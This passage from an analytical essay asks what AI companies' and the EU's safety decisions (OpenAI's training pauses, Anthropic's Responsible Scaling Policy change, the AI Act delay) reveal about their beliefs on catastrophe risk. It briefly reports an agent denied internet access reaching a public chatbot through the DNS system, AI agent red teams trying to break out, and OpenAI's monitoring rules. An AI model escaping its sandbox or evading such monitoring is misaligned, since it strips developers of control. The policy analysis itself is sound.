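OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives the company's own account of its response. OpenAI slowed down because of the July incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest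 planned training run on hold for longer, but continued smaller runs to test its safeguards.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no sum. Nor did it estimate the probability of another incident or the damage one could do. If it used maxmin and cared only about preventing harm, its decision implies that

reduction in highest expected harm ≥ cost of the pause.

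If the pause had any downside, OpenAI must have given some preventable harm an upper probability above zero. We can't calculate that probability from the inequality because both sides are unknown.

The length of a pause could in principle reveal more than the decision to pause. A company free to choose any length would end the pause when the drawbacks of one more day equaled the benefits. The observer would then have an equation instead of an inequality, as with a budget choice. But OpenAI reviewed its paused work item by item and resumed each part once it met the new standards. The two weeks may therefore reflect how long the engineers needed rather than how the company weighed an extra day of risk.

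OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. It requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. If OpenAI weighed computing power against harm, monitoring such a model must reduce the highest expected harm from each unit of computing by at least the value of 0.2 units. For weaker models, which the requirement leaves out, the reduction must be worth less than that, assuming monitoring would use the same proportion of computing power. This resembles the stylized record, with a measure adopted in one case and not required in another. But these limits still apply to a product of probability and harm, and OpenAI noted that the proportion varies substantially between kinds of work.

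The second pause followed an incident on September 20. According to Kahn, an agent that was not supposed to have internet access found it could send queries to a public chatbot through the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models and said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more simulated attacks. Training resumed on October 1, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

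OpenAI judged another day's pause worthwhile on September 20 but not on October 1. The safeguards had changed in between, so the two decisions concern different risks and shouldn't be treated as adopting and then declining the same restriction. OpenAI could have had the same beliefs throughout about what an agent would do if it escaped. An outsider can't easily tell how much the safeguards helped. Reuters also reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

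OpenAI's beliefs also changed. In August it thought that Astra *might* meet the Critical threshold, and by September 1, according to its *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra did. If this was the only change, the observer could carry a lower limit on the risk forward from the first pause to the second. Neither decision would supply an upper limit, because both were pauses.

The company's rules also make its decisions harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, even if the company does not plan to release it. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. Leaders who follow such a rule may be acting on a judgement that they or their predecessors made when they wrote it.

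OpenAI was under other pressures too. US lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Nine days before the second incident, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that employees had resigned and that chief executive Sam Altman had discussed a joint pause with rival companies. Heavy use of Astra had also left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If pausing training freed capacity for paying customers, OpenAI gave up less than it seemed to, and even a company with little fear of its agents might have paused.

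### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed a commitment in February 2026 without pausing or resuming anything. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 no longer commits the company to pausing regardless of what other developers do.

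The reason Anthropic gave in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. An observer who didn't know this reason might conclude that Anthropic had come to consider a catastrophe less likely.

In terms of the stylized record, this is a claim about how much of the loss a restriction would prevent. If the restriction costing 5 would prevent a fraction f of the loss of 100, declining it shows that b is at most 0.05/f.

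| Fraction of the loss prevented | What declining implies |
|---|---|
| 1 | b is at most 0.05 |
| 0.5 | b is at most 0.10 |
| 0.1 | b is at most 0.50 |
| 0.05 or less | Nothing |

A decision maker who expects the restriction to prevent a twentieth of the loss would not give up 5 for it even if disaster were certain. If she thinks it would make matters worse, she would reject it even if she had to give up nothing. Someone who accepts Anthropic's argument could therefore drop the commitment while believing the risk is very high.

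The new policy also covers other circumstances. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. So the same upper probability could lead to a delay in one situation but not in another. These promises fit the reason Anthropic gave, although a company worried only about losing customers to its rivals might make similar ones.

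In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels of safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this option because it thought it would defeat the purpose of the policy. Anthropic had activated the "ASL-3" safeguards, mainly directed at chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025 and found that it could do so "at reasonable costs", but it feared that the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to put in place.

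This resembles the stylized record, in which a cheap measure is adopted and an expensive one declined, only superficially. The measures here address different dangers, and failing to choose an impossible measure reveals nothing about beliefs, because it was never an option.

Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which put them in what it called a "zone of ambiguity", where it could argue neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. A maxmin decision maker with a wide prior set would make the same choice if the safeguards were not too burdensome, and so would someone with a single moderate probability. The evidence that Anthropic was unsure of the probability therefore comes from its description, not from the choice itself.

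Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments. In a forum discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter objected that the old policy had been written as an unconditional promise and that making it conditional was a massive change.

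If the commenter is right, Anthropic was willing to accept the possibility of pausing alone in 2023 but not in 2026. It may have changed its view of the danger, of what a lone pause would achieve, or of what it would lose by pausing. The change of policy puts no limit on Anthropic's upper probability of catastrophe unless the observer can rule out the last two explanations. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by July 8, so the observer also needs to know which rules applied on a given day.

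When OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So the fact that only one of them paused is weak evidence that they disagreed about how dangerous an uncontrolled model would be. They may have disagreed only about whether they had their models under control.

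### The EU's postponement of duties for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for high-risk systems. Many of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. To Vima's *EU delays high risk AI rules to 2027 after tech pushback* lists affected uses including biometric identification, job applications, exams, credit checks and law enforcement.

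The EU had several options besides keeping the original date. Some people had expected a general delay of one year. The Commission instead proposed to tie the start to the availability of technical standards and guidance, as CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains. Once the Commission confirmed that these were ready, the duties would apply after 6 months for the uses listed in one annex of the Act, and no later than December 2, 2027. For systems covered by another annex, they would apply after 12 months, and no later than August 2, 2028. The final agreement made these two deadlines the fixed start dates. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the December date is for stand-alone systems and the August date is for those embedded in products.

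The stated purpose was to give businesses the standards they needed before they had to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* also lists legal certainty and lower burdens for smaller companies as aims. To Vima reports that the proposal followed pushback from large technology firms.

If a single maxmin decision maker had chosen the delay, we could infer that

reduction in highest expected harm from applying the duties on time ≤ benefit of waiting.

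Postponing the duties risks only the harm they would have prevented during the delay, since they still apply later. Without standards, they might have prevented less harm in those months than they will once the standards exist. Most of the harms, such as a biased rejection of a job application, are individually small and happen to many people. The expected harm depends on how often they occur and how serious they are, so there is no single event whose probability the observer could infer. The postponement is therefore no evidence that European legislators consider an AI catastrophe unlikely.

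The choice of fixed dates over movable ones allows a narrower inference. Under the Commission's plan, the duties might have started earlier, but companies would not have known when. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* criticized the proposal for this unpredictability. By fixing the latest dates, legislators gave up the chance of earlier protection in return for certainty. If they were weighing only these two things, they must have valued the certainty at least as much as that chance.

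### Whose probabilities are they?

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers both had to approve the delay. Each body's members have different beliefs and interests, so the body may have no prior set of its own, even if every member has one.

Suppose that three officials decide on the two restrictions in the stylized record. All three use maxmin, and their upper probabilities are 0.005, 0.03 and 0.20. The restriction costing 1 is worth adopting for anyone whose upper probability is at least 0.01, and the one costing 5 for anyone whose upper probability is at least 0.05. What the observer infers depends on how the officials combine their votes:

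| Voting rule | Restriction costing 1 | Restriction costing 5 | Apparent value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Adopted | Declined | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| All must agree to adopt | Declined | Declined | At most 0.01 |
| Any one can impose it | Adopted | Adopted | At least 0.05 |

Under majority rule, the range contains the median official's upper probability but doesn't show how far apart the other officials' upper probabilities are. Under the other two rules, it contains the upper probability of the least or the most worried official.

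An institution can require different people to approve different decisions, so two of its decisions could reflect different people's beliefs. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible officer normally approve the company's assessment of its risks. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

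Bargaining can make a group of people who each have one prior look like a single person with several. Suppose at most one of two disasters, A and B, can occur, and each would cost 100. Preventing either one costs 1, and a combined bill that prevents both costs 2. Of three legislators, the first gives A a probability of 0.03 and B a probability of zero, the second gives B 0.03 and A zero, and the third thinks neither can happen.

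Majorities vote against preventing A and against preventing B, but the first two legislators both support the combined bill, because each would pay 2 to avoid an expected loss of 3. If the legislature had a single prior, the first two votes would imply that each disaster has a probability of at most 0.01, and the third would imply that the probabilities add up to at least 0.02. This is possible only if both probabilities are exactly 0.01 and the legislature was indifferent in all three votes.

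A maxmin decision maker who thinks that either A or B has a probability of 0.03, but doesn't know which, would make all three decisions without ties. Doing nothing is worth −3 to her. Preventing only one disaster is worth −4, because she pays 1 and could still lose 3 in expectation from the other. Preventing both is worth −2. An observer would conclude that the legislature was uncertain about the probabilities, although none of its members was.

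A company's own interests also differ from those of the public. Suppose that a company, and not a government, made the two decisions in the stylized record, and that the observer overlooked one fact about it:

| What the observer overlooked | Actual range for b |
|---|---|
| The company would bear only 10 of the loss of 100 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| The declined restriction would also have lost it 15 in sales to rivals | 0.01 to 0.20 |
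| The law imposed a fine of at least 1 for not adopting the first restriction | 0 to 0.05 |

In the first case, the observer would think the company far less worried than it is. In the last, the fine alone would have been reason enough to adopt the restriction, so the observer learns nothing about the company's beliefs from the adoption. The threat of a new law can have the same effect as a fine. If rivals agree to pause together, that can remove the cost in the second row, and a company might then accept a restriction it had declined before, even though its beliefs have not changed.

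### Inferring probabilities from asset prices

Share and bond prices provide a richer record than a few official decisions, and several economists and forecasters have tried to connect them to beliefs about AI. These are the beliefs of investors, who may know more or less than policymakers.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used interest rates as evidence against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can, arriving soon. If investors expected to be much richer soon, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates. In May 2023 the one-year real interest rate was 1.2%, which the paper called "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years. The 30-year rate, then 1.6%, is better evidence, because a one-year loan depends mainly on what people expect over the next year. Either rate shows at most what investors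 believed in 2023, and both AI and investors' beliefs have changed a great deal since then.

Interest rates also depend on why people save. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which households that are wealthier when transformative AI arrives control more of the labour it performs, which gives people another reason to save beforehand. The model takes published forecasts of the arrival date as given and calculates interest rates for different strengths of this motive. To infer anything about the date from interest rates, an observer would first have to know how strong the motive is.

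Share prices raise a similar difficulty. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) sets out the standard theory, in which an asset's price is the expected value of its payoff multiplied by a discount factor that is larger in states where investors need money more. A price therefore reveals only the product of a probability and a value of money, as the insurance decision of the woman with the paralysed husband did.

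In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a "singularity" raises total consumption by 50% but halves a typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies gain, so their shares are a form of insurance. With the model's risk-aversion parameter of 4, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after a singularity as before. If the probability of a singularity is 0.5%, a contract that pays only in that event would therefore sell, apart from ordinary discounting, for what a risk-neutral investor would pay if the probability were about 1.6%.

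The model also predicts how expensive shares should be relative to their dividends. With no risk of extinction, it gives these figures:

| Annual probability of a singularity | Price-dividend ratio of AI shares, as a multiple of that of other shares |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 1.4 |
| 1% | 2 |

If there were no risk of extinction, an observer who found a multiple of 1.4 could infer a 0.5% probability of a singularity. Extinction risk lowers the premium on AI shares, because insurance doesn't help someone who doesn't survive. A higher probability of a singularity, combined with some chance that it causes extinction, could therefore produce the same multiple, so the multiple alone can't determine both probabilities. The calculation also depends on the assumed effects on consumption and on AI companies' share of the economy.

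If investors use maxmin, prices reveal even less. Even with linear payoffs and unlimited trading, they show only one prior that all the investors share, not how wide any investor's set is.

### When the inference is useful

Despite these difficulties, the exercise is useful, above all for finding inconsistent decisions. Suppose a government pays 5 to prevent one possible disaster and later refuses to pay 1 to prevent another that would be equally bad and, in its view, equally likely. If the loss is L, the first decision requires b to be at least 5/L and the second requires it to be at most 1/L. No value of L satisfies both conditions, so an observer who knows that the two disasters are alike in these ways can detect the inconsistency without knowing how bad either would be. The government can then explain what distinguishes the two cases or change one of its decisions.

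Outsiders can also use decisions to test what people say. Suppose a company's leaders state that a catastrophe has an upper probability of 0.10 and would cost 1,000, but decline a restriction costing 5. If they use maxmin and bear the whole loss, their highest expected loss is 100, so they must believe that the restriction would prevent at most 5% of it. They may have good reasons for that belief. Few companies would volunteer it, but outsiders can infer it from the decision and ask for the reasons.

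The objection is that an analyst would usually have to invent most of the numbers in this calculation. OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU did not attach a total cost, an expected loss and an estimate of effectiveness to the decisions above. If the analyst's guesses about the loss and the effectiveness could each be ten times too high or too low, the implied probability could be a hundred times too high or too low. Once published, it would still look like the decision maker's own estimate. Decision makers who expect such calculations would also have an incentive to exaggerate the cost of whatever they decline to do.

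The objection is much stronger against estimating probabilities than against checking consistency. A consistency check needs only two comparable decisions, and the unknown quantities cancel out when the two are compared. But even such pairs are hard to find. OpenAI's two pauses came only weeks apart, but its safeguards and its assessment of Astra both changed between them.

### Records that would reveal more

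A list of rejected options would help most where costs are already known. If a government has considered restrictions costing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on separate occasions and adopted only the first three, its upper probability in the stylized example is between 0.03 and 0.04. Options that nobody raised don't help narrow this range, and the minutes would need to show that each rejected option was feasible and that officials turned it down because of its cost.

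With estimates of the losses from a disaster, an observer could convert limits on expected harm into limits on probability. Companies have begun to produce documents that could contain such estimates. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which the company explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a developer be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Neither requires a numerical estimate of losses, so an observer might still be unable to distinguish a small chance of a huge disaster from a larger chance of a moderate one.

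Thresholds set in advance can be more informative than the decisions they lead to. Suppose a company promises to pause whenever independent testers put the probability of a disaster above 0.02. If it chose that number by weighing costs against losses, then pausing and continuing are equally good at 0.02, so the loss that a pause prevents must be 50 times the cost of pausing. The observer could use this ratio to interpret the company's other decisions. Existing thresholds, however, are based on capability rather than probability. One of Anthropic's, for example, is the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic also found its earlier thresholds more ambiguous than expected, and some models came close to them without clearly crossing them.

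Repeated decisions under the same rule would also help. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. A log of these alerts, with the cost of each pause and the results of later investigations, could show how often the company accepts a costly interruption and for what level of risk. But because the teams would be applying a rule, the log would mainly reveal the beliefs of whoever wrote the rule.

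Finally, if officials stated a range of probabilities when they made a decision, an observer could test maxmin instead of assuming it. Suppose a government says that the probability of disaster is between 0.005 and 0.08, then adopts the restriction costing 1 and declines the one costing 5. A maxmin government with that range would have adopted both, because its highest expected loss is 8. A government that used the midpoint, 0.0425, would have adopted only the first. The test requires officials to state their range honestly, but they would usually have no payment at stake, unlike the students who bet on chips and temperatures. Officials would also need to state a new range for each decision, so that the observer could tell a change in beliefs from an inconsistent decision.
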